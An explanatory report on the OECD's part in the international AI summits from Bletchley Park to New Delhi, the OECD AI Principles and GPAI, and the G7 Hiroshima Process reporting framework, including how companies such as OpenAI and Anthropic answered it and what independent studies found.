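# The OECD's Part in the AI Safety Summits and the International AI Safety Report

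## What is the OECD, and what did it do at the AI summits?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries, established in 1961 and based in Paris. Most of its members are rich democracies, and more than two thirds are European. It collects statistics, compares national policies and writes standards on subjects from tax to schooling, and it has worked on artificial intelligence since 2016. The OECD has attended all four international AI summits that governments have held since November 2023, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. It also nominates a member to the panel that advises the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research on general-purpose AI that grew out of the first summit.

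The OECD cannot fine a company or order it to do anything. Its Council, where every member country has a seat, can adopt Decisions, which legally bind members, and Recommendations, which do not. The OECD's standard on AI is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its background pages describe a Recommendation as a political commitment, with "an expectation that Adherents will do their best" to carry it out.

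At the OECD, member governments make the decisions and the Secretariat, the permanent staff under Secretary-General Mathias Cormann, drafts the documents. Governments discuss AI in the Digital Policy Committee, which appears under other names in older documents. According to the OECD's *In-Depth Evaluation of the Committee on Digital Economy Policy* (2021), it began in 1982 as the Committee for Information, Computer and Communications Policy and became the Committee on Digital Economy Policy in 2014. The committee set up a Working Party on AI Governance in 2022. The Secretariat also does research, convenes outside experts and runs the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a public website of AI policies and data. One paper (OECD, 2025) followed the usual procedure: the committee approved and declassified it in November 2025, and the Secretariat prepared it for publication. Much of what "the OECD" did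 around the summits was Secretariat work, and the Secretariat's blog posts carry a disclaimer that they do not necessarily reflect the views of member governments.

### The AI Principles and GPAI

The Recommendation, usually called the OECD AI Principles, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The Council adopted it in May 2019, and the G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from it a month later. Half of the text sets out principles for everyone who helps build or run AI systems: inclusive growth and well-being, respect for human rights and the rule of law, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. The other half contains advice for governments on research funding, data and computing infrastructure, regulation, skills and international co-operation.

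The Council has revised the text twice. On 8 November 2023, six days after the Bletchley summit closed, it changed the definition of an "AI system" to make clear that the term includes systems that generate content. On 3 May 2024 it added passages on safety, misuse, disinformation and the environment. The main safety addition requires that people have the means to override, repair or safely take out of service systems that risk causing undue harm or show undesired behaviour. The OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents at that point, including the European Union. The revised Principles still set no separate duties for developers of the most capable models, which were the reason for holding the summits.

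The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) was a separate group until 2024. Fourteen countries and the EU founded it in 2020 to connect AI research with policy, and the OECD housed its secretariat. In July 2024 its ministers met in New Delhi and issued a declaration (GPAI, 2024) announcing an "integrated partnership" of all OECD members and all GPAI countries, under the GPAI name and on the basis of the OECD Recommendation. This meeting was separate from the much larger AI summit held in the same city in 2026. The OECD (2024) put the partnership's initial membership at 44 countries. Under the terms in a GPAI (2024) paper, all members have equal footing whatever their status in the OECD, the secretariat is inside the OECD, and the partnership follows the OECD's rules of procedure.

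### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The United Kingdom convened the first summit to discuss "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models at the time. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes seven multilateral organisations: the Council of Europe, the European Commission, GPAI, the International Telecommunication Union, the OECD, UNESCO and the United Nations. GPAI and the OECD appear separately because they did not merge until eight months later. The list doesn't include individuals' names, so it doesn't show who represented the OECD.

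The OECD signed nothing at Bletchley Park. The Bletchley Declaration was an agreement among the "countries attending". The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which is the host's account of the discussion and not a negotiated text, mentions the OECD several times. It reports that participants welcomed the work of the OECD's Policy Observatory and its Expert Group on AI Futures as contributions to a sound evidence base. The Expert Group, a panel of 54 outside experts, had first met in July. Several countries also welcomed the coming review of the OECD's AI Principles, which led to the revision of May 2024. The UK and others called the role of bodies such as the OECD and GPAI "vital" in supplying evidence and policy guidance.

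These warm words give the OECD a supporting role. The summit gave its main practical work to others. Governments and companies agreed that states would test new models before release, partly through new AI safety institutes, and the UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the scientific report. In the passage that mentions the OECD's review, the UK also credited UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI with the broadest international applicability of any such text.

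### Seoul, May 2024, and the question of risk thresholds

South Korea and the UK hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, much of it by video link. The UK government's list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), was shorter than the first summit's. It named only three multilateral organisations, the European Commission, the OECD and the United Nations, and no longer included GPAI, UNESCO or the Council of Europe. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada said the OECD took part in the leaders' session, alongside the G7, Singapore and the UN. *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*, from the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, reported that the heads of the UN and the OECD attended. For the OECD that would mean Cormann, though the article did not name him.

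The OECD again attended but did not sign the declaration. Ten countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). Their leaders welcomed "the recently updated OECD AI principles", which had been updated less than three weeks earlier, and named the OECD among six bodies or groups of bodies through which they wanted to co-operate. They also promised to help put into practice the G7's voluntary Code of Conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the OECD would soon have a large part in that work.

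The next day, ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed to a second text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It does not mention the OECD, but it covers a subject on which the OECD was about to start work. The ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe unless someone acted to reduce it. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

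Nine weeks later, on 26 July, the OECD opened a public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI, as Digital Policy Alert recorded in *OECD inquiry into establishing risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2024). The consultation followed from the summit in subject and timing, but there is no sign of a mandate. In the OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, the Secretariat, writing on behalf of the three co-chairs of the AI Futures group, put the Seoul commitments first among five developments that made the topic pressing, but did not claim that the ministers had asked for the consultation. The other developments included American voluntary commitments, company safety policies, and laws that use computing power as a trigger, such as the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Secretariat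 also noted the complaint that such compute thresholds are somewhat arbitrary.

The consultation, extended to 1 October, drew 45 contributions. A parallel survey reached 166 people in the OECD's own network of AI experts. At a meeting in November 2024, which the OECD (2025) later summarised, the researchers reported agreement on a few points:

- Neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.
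- Different purposes need different kinds of threshold.
- A good threshold is one that outsiders can verify and authorities can enforce, and that will not soon be out of date.

They also reported that those who set thresholds may have conflicts of interest, that there are no reliable methods for estimating the risks, and that respondents disagreed about what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. In the discussion, some experts distinguished how much risk a society will tolerate, which is a question of values, from how much risk a given system poses, which is at least in principle a question of fact. Setting a threshold requires answering both questions.

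So by the date the Seoul ministers had in mind, the OECD could list the qualities a threshold should have but had not produced an actual threshold. The full survey results came out in August 2025, half a year after Paris, in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). Three of the six authors worked at the OECD. The survey is still useful as a record of opinion, but the people surveyed already belonged to the OECD's circle of advisers.

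### Paris, February 2025

The third summit took place in Paris, where the OECD is based, and the organisation gave it much more attention than the earlier ones. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025) listed Cormann as attending a round table on trust and then the plenary with heads of state at the summit itself, held at the Grand Palais on 10 and 11 February. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, includes a photograph of him speaking on stage with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau.

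The OECD probably signed the final text, although one published list of signatories omits it. The French presidency's press service released the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) on 11 February with 73 numbered signatories. The OECD is number 63, and GPAI is number 65, listed under its French initials seven months after the merger. A day later, the Canadian Prime Minister's Office published the same text, as AI Action Summit (2025), with a list of "signatory countries" that does not include the OECD. The French list was compiled hastily and names Estonia twice, but the Canadian list also leaves out the UN, UNESCO and every private organisation. Besides states, it keeps only the EU and the African Union Commission, so it seems to have been trimmed to governments and similar bodies.

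Signing the statement committed the OECD to very little. In the body of the statement, the participants acknowledged "the works of" the OECD in a list of existing initiatives, from UN resolutions to the G20, but gave it no task.

Most of the OECD's activity that week took place outside the Grand Palais. On 7 February, at its own headquarters, it launched the framework through which companies report how they apply the G7 Code of Conduct. Its announced programme for the days around the summit had more than a dozen entries. It hosted a two-day conference on safe and ethical AI, and planned round tables on privacy with the French and Korean data protection authorities and a meeting on AI's use of energy and water. It also had new research to present, including a survey of over 6,000 firms in six countries on software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. Only some of this concerned the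 dangers of advanced models, and the OECD also used the occasion to show work from its education, employment and data policy departments.

The thresholds project was discussed on 7 February at a satellite conference, three days before the summit opened. The OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, brought together AI companies and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. The two organisers later described the discussion in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Some participants doubted that anyone could set such a figure for AI, because there are few records of past incidents and a general-purpose system can go wrong in too many different ways. Others answered that nuclear power was also new when its engineers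 began to talk about thresholds. The session ended with open questions about measurement, co-ordination and what to do after a threshold is breached, much the same difficulties as in November.

### New Delhi, February 2026

Cormann gave a keynote on the last day of the India AI Impact Summit, which the OECD's calendar (2026) lists as running from 16 to 20 February. He spoke mainly about economic opportunity. According to Digital Watch's summary, *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026), he said that AI could raise labour productivity in OECD and G20 countries by up to one percentage point a year over the next decade, and that AI firms now receive 61% of the world's venture capital.

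The OECD seems not to have signed the New Delhi Declaration. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, counted 86 countries and two international organisations among the signatories, the Deccan Chronicle reported in *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). MLex, a regulatory news service, named the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development as endorsers in *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026). If those are the two organisations the minister counted, the OECD did not sign. However, MLex gave a total of 89, one more than the minister's 88, so this is not quite certain.

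The more substantial event was a closed meeting of GPAI ministers on 20 February, which India hosted on the margins of the summit. The co-chairs' statement from GPAI (2026) lists projects the ministers chose for the partnership's future work, including a contribution to the Trusted AI Commons, one of the summit's deliverables. The same entry includes a plan to expand the OECD's online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI through a call for open-source submissions. The ministers backed the Commons in principle but set no budget or date. They also wanted more companies to use the reporting framework, and they wanted an "AI Policy Toolkit" written jointly with countries outside GPAI. The statement includes no role for GPAI in the next summit and ends with a general promise to turn shared principles into practical tools.

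### Who makes the standards?

Some of the OECD's own advisers have objected that an organisation of mostly rich countries writes what is then presented to the rest of the world as the international standard. At the first meeting of the AI Futures group, according to the summary by the OECD (2023), some members warned against an asymmetry between the OECD as "standard maker" and developing countries as "standard takers", and said these countries might prefer to govern AI differently. The attendance list for that meeting supports their concern, since nobody on it had an affiliation in Africa, Latin America, China or India. The Secretary-General acknowledged in a note circulated to the Council in April 2024 that much of the world's output, population and trade lies outside the membership (OECD, 2024).

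No country has to adopt an OECD standard, since a Recommendation does not bind even the members, but there is indirect pressure to do so. The same note describes it as a success that national and regional lawmakers can use the OECD's definition of an AI system, and a country that had no say in the wording may still encounter it in the laws of its trading partners.

The OECD responds that countries outside its membership can also take part, since any country may adhere to the Principles and GPAI gives non-members an equal seat. This response has some merit. Singapore, a non-member, co-chaired the 2026 ministerial meeting with South Korea, a member, and India, also a non-member, chaired GPAI during the merger negotiations. These countries help approve the work programme and admit new members, by consensus.

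The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists 46 countries and the EU as members of GPAI. Eight of the countries are outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Senegal is the only African member. Ministers called on all countries to join in 2024, and the OECD had hoped for developing and emerging economies in particular, but the net gain since then is two, Malta and Saudi Arabia, neither of them poor. Eight of the 27 governments on the British guest list for Bletchley Park are still not in GPAI, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

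The conditions for joining GPAI matter more than the membership numbers. A country must first adhere to the OECD Recommendation, then pay €20,000 a year and get the consent of every existing member. It gets an equal say in what GPAI does next, but it has to accept the Recommendation as it stands. Changes to the Recommendation go through the Digital Policy Committee and the OECD Council, and only OECD members vote in the Council. The reply is therefore quite a good defence of GPAI but a rather poor one of the Principles. The committee must next report to the Council on the Principles by May 2029, and non-members could be given a real share in the drafting then.

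## How does the reporting framework launched at the Paris summit work?

The reporting framework is a questionnaire for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD publishes their answers on its website, and readers draw their own conclusions. The OECD launched the framework in the days before the Paris summit. The task came from the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, which since 2023 had wanted a way to monitor its own Code of Conduct.

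### From Hiroshima to Paris

Japan began the Hiroshima AI Process when it chaired the G7 in 2023. Its main product for companies is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) gives the publication date as 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Under the Code's 11 actions, developers should:

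1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and during deployment
2. find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after deployment
3. report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do
4. share information and report incidents
5. adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management
6. invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders
7. help users recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks
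8. give priority to research on reducing risks
9. give priority to systems that address problems such as climate change, health and education
10. help develop and adopt international technical standards
11. manage the quality of their data, and protect personal data and intellectual property

The G7 offered this voluntary guidance for use "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules, and accepted that countries would apply it in different ways. In the same document, the governments promised to propose monitoring tools in consultation with the OECD and GPAI. According to Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, the ministers endorsed the whole Hiroshima package, including the Code, on 1 December 2023.

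The G7 digital ministers returned to the promise at Trento on 15 March 2024, under Italy's presidency. The Trento Declaration gave the OECD a fairly modest role, with the ministers looking forward to developing "mechanisms to monitor the application of the Code of Conduct" with its support. The G7's working group on digital policy made a firmer request. The Italian presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) says that the group called on the OECD to identify and develop the mechanisms, and that the G7 leaders confirmed the plan in Apulia.

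The OECD drafted a questionnaire with advice from companies, academics and civil society, and piloted it in the summer of 2024 with 20 organisations in 10 countries. The pilot began on 9 July according to the Italian presidency, but on 19 July according to the G7 (2024) ministers; both gave 6 September as the end date. The participants included developers, research institutes and AI auditing firms. Five of the ten countries, including Israel and Switzerland, are outside the G7, and neither Italy nor France was among the ten. The OECD then had to compare the draft with existing reporting schemes, cut duplication where it could, and design an online form. It published its report on the pilot on 23 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*.

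The OECD and the French government co-hosted the launch at the Paris summit on 7 February 2025. In its notice of the event, the OECD said the task came from the G7's request and the Trento Declaration, and did not claim a mandate from the summit.

The OECD's *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* listed 13 companies that had already pledged to report, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some of the largest developers had also helped to test the questionnaire. The OECD's home page for version 1, *G7 reporting framework*, described the organisation's work as "informed by leading AI developers". Such involvement is hard to avoid in a voluntary scheme, since nobody has to answer, but it gave companies a say in the questions the public would use to judge them.

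The G7 governments have meanwhile looked for support elsewhere. Countries that back the aims of the Hiroshima AI Process can join its Friends Group. Brookings, an American think tank, put the group at 57 countries and one region, and *Hiroshima AI Process*, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), puts it at 66 countries by March 2026. Membership does not oblige a country's companies to file anything. CAIDP, an advocacy organisation, belongs to the companion Partners' Community, whose members encourage developers to report.

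### How version 1 worked

Under the OECD rules for version 1, an organisation could report if its home country belonged to the OECD or GPAI, or adhered to the OECD AI Principles. Organisations from many countries outside the G7 could therefore report, but those from China could not, because China meets none of the three conditions. The organisation had to answer every question in an online form and attest that the answers were accurate to the best of its knowledge. In *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework*, the OECD Secretariat estimated that this would take three to four hours and told organisations to leave out confidential data.

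The form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions under seven themes:

| Theme | Questions | Actions of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
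| Authenticity and origin of content | 2 | 7, 10 |
| Research on safety and social risks | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| Human and global interests | 4 | 9 |

Every action appears at least once, but the OECD tied the actions to whole themes rather than to individual questions, so a reader who wants to know how a company applies Action 10, on technical standards, has to search five themes. Most questions called for free text, and some combined several questions. One under the first theme, for example, covered risk metrics and their caveats, access to channels for reporting incidents, and rewards for people who disclose flaws.

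The Secretariat checked that each report came from an organisation in an eligible country, answered every question and had working links. It did not check whether the answers were true. The OECD then published the report in full and listed the organisation under the "HAIP Brand" (short for Hiroshima AI Process). Being listed is not an endorsement of the organisation's practices or systems, or a certificate that it complies with the Code.

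The OECD could remove an organisation that failed to report each year, ignored a request for more information, gave inaccurate answers or acted contrary to its answers. But the Secretariat did not examine the substance of the answers, so a false one would probably be discovered only if an outsider noticed it.

The yearly update was also less strict in practice than in the rules. The rules required a new report at least every 12 months, but the OECD told organisations in its launch announcement that they were "welcome to update their reports annually". On the OECD's list of published reports, OpenAI and Microsoft each have one for the second quarter of 2025 and no other until the third quarter of 2026. The OECD replaced the questionnaire in between, which may explain the delay.

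### One action and one company's answer

Under Action 1 of the Code, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks. The G7 listed dangers including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It wanted developers to use internal and independent testing, at several points and in secure environments, so that their systems "do not pose unreasonable risks".

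The form opens with the questions closest to this action. The OECD asked how an organisation classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks", how it identifies and evaluates them, and how it tests whether a system is fit to move beyond development. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published on 15 April 2025, answers all three fairly fully.

To explain how it classifies risks, OpenAI referred to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model that scores "High" for a dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI can deploy it, and one that scores "Critical" needs them before OpenAI can develop it further. The company said it evaluates models for chemical, biological and cybersecurity risks and for the ability to act autonomously. As an example of testing, it said that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages,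 had probed its model GPT-4o before the launch. It also named the American and British AI safety institutes and two independent laboratories, METR and Apollo, as outside assessors.

A reader learns from this that OpenAI has a rule for holding back a model, which dangers the rule covers, and who outside the company has examined some of its models. Outsiders can check part of this information, since METR or Apollo could contradict a false account of their work.

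In the same answers, OpenAI does not say what the threshold for "High" is or how much safeguarding is sufficient. It also does not say whether any model had reached that threshold, or whether it had ever delayed a release because of a test. Some of the detail is in documents OpenAI linked to, such as its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. But the OECD's questions are about the organisation as a whole, so even a complete set of answers is not a risk assessment of any particular model.

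OpenAI's answer on secure testing, under the next theme, is similarly vague. The company first said that testing takes place in environments with high security standards, then said that it conducts "certain types of testing" there, particularly on unreleased models or with sensitive data. It did not specify which tests it runs elsewhere.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) came out on the same day. Anthropic answered the same three questions only by referring readers to its Transparency Hub, a set of pages on its website. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, Anthropic's report is 10 pages long and OpenAI's is 30.

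To avoid repetition, Anthropic's 2025 report refers readers to pages on the company's hub, but Anthropic has changed those pages since filing, so readers today won't find quite the same text. An earlier copy of the hub described the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, as both an internal guidebook and a model for the industry. Anthropic's later *Voluntary Commitments* distinguishes this voluntary policy from a separate framework for complying with SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI.

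### Version 2.0

The free-text form made the reports hard to compare. *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* (Hersey, 2025) attributed the wide variation among the first reports partly to this lack of structure. The OECD discussed the framework at the New Delhi summit on 17 February 2026, in a session with Japan's communications ministry, Infosys and Microsoft. In March it invited organisations to try a revised form (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*). After a pilot with participants from seven countries, it launched version 2.0 on 28 May, again in Paris, alongside a G7 ministerial meeting (OECD, 2026).

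A respondent now begins by stating its role. A model developer builds and trains models, an application developer turns models into products or services, and a deployer puts those products to use. The OECD recommends a set of questions for each role, but the three sets overlap heavily. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* recommends 30 of its 31 numbered questions for model developers and 22 for deployers. Only one question, on the sources of training data, is meant mainly for model developers.

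Many questions now start with boxes to tick, followed by space for free text. On risk evaluation, for example, an organisation can tick internal or independent red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and then state whether a national AI safety institute took part. Ticked boxes are much easier to compare than pages of prose, but they show little about the quality of the work, because a firm that spent an afternoon on red-teaming ticks the same box as one that spent six months.

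The new form also covers some of what was missing from OpenAI's 2025 answers. The OECD asks how an organisation sets the thresholds at which severe risks become unreasonable, and refers to the commitments companies made at the Seoul summit. It also asks who has the authority to deploy a system and what evidence they must have. An organisation without formal thresholds may describe its decision process instead. The OECD still does not require test results for individual models, but it asks whether and where the organisation publishes a summary of them.

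Several additions concern AI agents, systems that plan and act with some autonomy, for instance by using other software. Organisations that build or use agents can tick the controls they apply, such as limits on the tools an agent may use, human approval for sensitive actions, monitoring and logs. They can also tick "Not currently implemented". Other boxes cover risks from several agents interacting and ways to interrupt an agent mid-task. Two further items, on testing models in more languages and on publishing statistics about AI use, come from the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which are voluntary and date from the 2026 summit.

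The OECD presented version 2.0 as a streamlined form that would help small and medium-sized firms in particular. It is probably quicker to fill in, but it is not shorter. It has 31 numbered questions and more than 40 lettered follow-ups, although many of the follow-ups apply only after a certain answer. Small firms benefit mainly because they can leave blank any stage of development in which they have no part, and tick a box where a supplier handles security under contract. Most questions also have a field for the tools and metrics an organisation uses, where respondents can cite entries in the OECD's online catalogue or propose new ones.

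The OECD's launch notice did not mention some wording changes. In version 1, the question on research covered "bias and disinformation" and "fairness". The corresponding boxes in version 2.0 are for "data quality and representativeness", "information integrity" and "system performance and outcomes". Two questions in version 1 referred to the UN Sustainable Development Goals, but version 2.0 has a more general question about benefits to society. The Code still contains the older terms.

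### The comparison with EU law

The EU's AI Act also requires developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission can fine developers that do not comply. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties, which apply whether or not a company signs the code.

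The EU's rules cover largely the same subjects as the OECD's form. *Bridging frameworks*, a September 2026 OECD blog post by Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, cites a comparison by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. CeSIA found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 of the form refer to requirements that the EU regime covers, and that 58% of these align strongly or partly with the EU's requirements. So about 46% of all the questions match those requirements at least in part. Ségerie and Salter conclude that a company can reuse evidence it has prepared for the EU when it writes its OECD report, which seems right.

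CeSIA's figures show how much of the OECD's form the EU rules cover. They don't show how much of EU law a completed form would satisfy, so they don't establish that an OECD report can serve as evidence of compliance in the EU. For example, the OECD asks how an organisation shares information about incidents, whereas under the AI Act the developer of a model with systemic risk must report each serious incident to the authorities. A company could describe an excellent procedure to the OECD and still break the law by failing to report a serious incident. The OECD states in its disclaimer that participation "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks".

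One advantage of the OECD report is that anyone can read it. Much of what developers send to the EU's regulators is confidential, so customers and researchers may learn things about a company's practices from the voluntary report that they could not learn from its legal filings.

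## What have the companies' reports shown?

By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organisations. The companies describe many procedures for managing risk, but they give few figures on how well these work. Nobody has published evidence that filing a report changed what a company does.

### Who has reported

Sources give different totals for the first round because organisations kept filing throughout 2025. The OECD announced the first 19 reports in April, in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. TELUS Digital filed the 20th on 28 May, and the OECD analysed those 20 that September. Reports from Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA brought the total to 24 by 18 November, in time for the Brookings study, and one from Infosys made it 25 on 29 December. *Inside AI risk management*, an OECD blog post from November 2026, says the 2025 analysis covered all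 25, but the last five came out after it.

Bogen and colleagues counted nine organisations from Japan and seven from the United States among the first 24. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. France, Italy and the UK were the only G7 countries with none. Not all the organisations were AI developers in the usual sense, and the South Korean one was a preparatory school. Eighteen of the 24 were large, with at least 250 employees, three were medium-sized and three had fewer than ten staff.

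When the OECD launched version 2.0 in May 2026, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, according to the OECD (2026). The OECD received 31 reports between June and September and published them together on 2 October, and four more followed in November. Only about 20 of the 55 or so organisations on the pledge list had a published report by the end of November. The total number of reports is higher because about a third of the first 31 came from organisations not on the list, including Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT. The share of pledging organisations with a report may still rise, because the OECD has moved the deadline for reports to be included in its next analysis from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027.

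The mix of countries also changed. Nine of the 31 reports are French, probably because the launch took place in Paris under France's G7 presidency. Sixteen of the 25 first-round organisations filed again. The other nine, including Amazon and SoftBank, have now gone longer than the 12 months that the version 1 rules allowed between reports, though the OECD still lists their old reports.

The OECD's list of published reports gives this record for the best-known Western developers of general-purpose models:

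| Developer | 2025 | 2026 (version 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reported | Reported |
| Google | Reported | Appears to have reported |
| Microsoft | Reported | Reported |
| OpenAI | Reported | Reported |
| Amazon | Reported | Pledged, no report yet |
| Cohere | No report | Reported |
| Mistral AI | No report | Pledged, no report yet |
| Meta | No report | No report |
| xAI | No report | No report |

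Meta and Mistral AI helped to design the questionnaire. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists them among the 17 organisations on the task force that advised the OECD. Bogen and colleagues pointed out that fewer than half of the 17 had reported by November 2025. That figure is slightly unfair, since the 17 included bodies that do not sell advanced models, such as the non-profit SaferAI and the French testing laboratory LNE. OpenText, another member, has since filed a report, but Meta has not answered the questionnaire in either round.

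### What the companies describe

For the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, the staff read the first 20 reports and set out the practices they found under the questionnaire's seven themes. They called the results preliminary. Their summary, the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, lists ten findings, and several of them concern differences between types of company:

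- Developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms pay more attention to risks for society as a whole and have more advanced ways of evaluating them.
- Firms that sell to consumers publish documents about their models. Firms that sell to other businesses disclose information mainly in contracts, which the public cannot read.
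- Most organisations tell users when AI is involved. Only some larger firms are trying out watermarks, cryptographic signatures or similar tools that help people trace where content came from.
- Organisations often work with academics and governments, but less with civil society.

The staff also found that companies protect their systems in several layers. A company might filter the training data, adjust the model, moderate its outputs and release it in stages. A few companies were considering the security problems of artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most kinds of tasks.

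The companies' reports are a useful catalogue of what they say they do. In its press release, the OECD (2025) went further and announced that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". OECD staff had read the companies' own accounts and had not tested any systems, so they could show only that the developers reported such steps.

The tick-boxes in version 2.0 have made it easier to count practices. The OECD published the first detailed results, which concern AI agents, in *Governing agentic AI* in December 2026. Of the 31 organisations that reported by September, 26 build or deploy agents. Some have a handful for internal research, while others have put them into thousands of product releases. Twenty of the 26 (77%) reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 explained how their risk management covers agents from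 development through to use.

Only eight companies (31%) described assessing both an agent's model and the system around it, meaning the tools the agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, the other software it connects to and the work it supports. This matters because a model that is harmless in a chat window may do real damage once it can send payments or delete files. One of the eight has fewer than ten employees, so a company did not have to be large to take this approach.

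The other 18 may do such assessments without describing them. But organisations that volunteer to publish a report are probably more careful than most, so the true share among all users of agents could well be lower than 31%.

### Why the reports are hard to compare

Bogen and colleagues published the fullest independent study in January 2026 for Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights non-profit. They read all 24 reports then available, surveyed 110 people and interviewed designers of the framework, civil society representatives and practitioners at major AI companies.

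The survey is the weakest part. Its respondents came from LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. About half of all respondents knew of the framework, but not in detail. People recruited this way are more likely than most to have heard of it, so awareness elsewhere is probably lower.

Their reading of the reports is stronger evidence. The reports range from 9 pages, for the German consultancy Data Privacy and AI, to 60, for Microsoft, but length is a poor guide to content. TELUS Digital's report is the second longest, at 43 pages in the table by Bogen and colleagues, even though the company marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

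The reports also differed in scope and perspective. Thirteen companies described practices across the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Eight wrote as developers and six as deployers, while the rest combined the two or took some other approach. A reader comparing two reports may therefore be comparing one firm's general policy with another's tests of a single product. About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links, and some gave links instead of answers.

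A more serious problem is that the companies described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates, benchmark scores or other figures that would show whether these worked. Most also failed to distinguish practices already in use from pilots and plans. If a company writes that it has a process for escalating dangerous test results, a reader often can't tell whether staff have ever used it.

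Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company could answer by confirming that it had a policy. On privacy, for instance, companies tended to say they had policies and practices but gave little detail on how they hide personal data in training material or stop a model from revealing it.

The developers of the most capable models have the staff to answer at length, but some pointed readers to their own published documents and were vague about how their policies work in practice. Bogen and colleagues suggest that firms under heavy public scrutiny may prefer to manage their disclosure this way. Smaller companies more often answered directly, though some used their reports partly as advertising.

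Google, Microsoft and Amazon give Brookings unrestricted donations, and one of the study's ten authors, Joshua Meltzer, had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time it came out. The study still criticizes large developers, which suggests that these ties did not soften its findings much. Its recommendations are milder, and none would make outside checks compulsory.

### Should anyone score or check the reports?

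In April and May 2025, Ema and colleagues interviewed staff from 11 of the first 19 participants, for 30 to 45 minutes per company. Most interviewees had drafted their company's report, and they spoke for themselves rather than their employers. Seven of the companies were Japanese, and the other four were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The interviews did not include Anthropic or any small or medium-sized participant, so they mainly show how large companies see the exercise.

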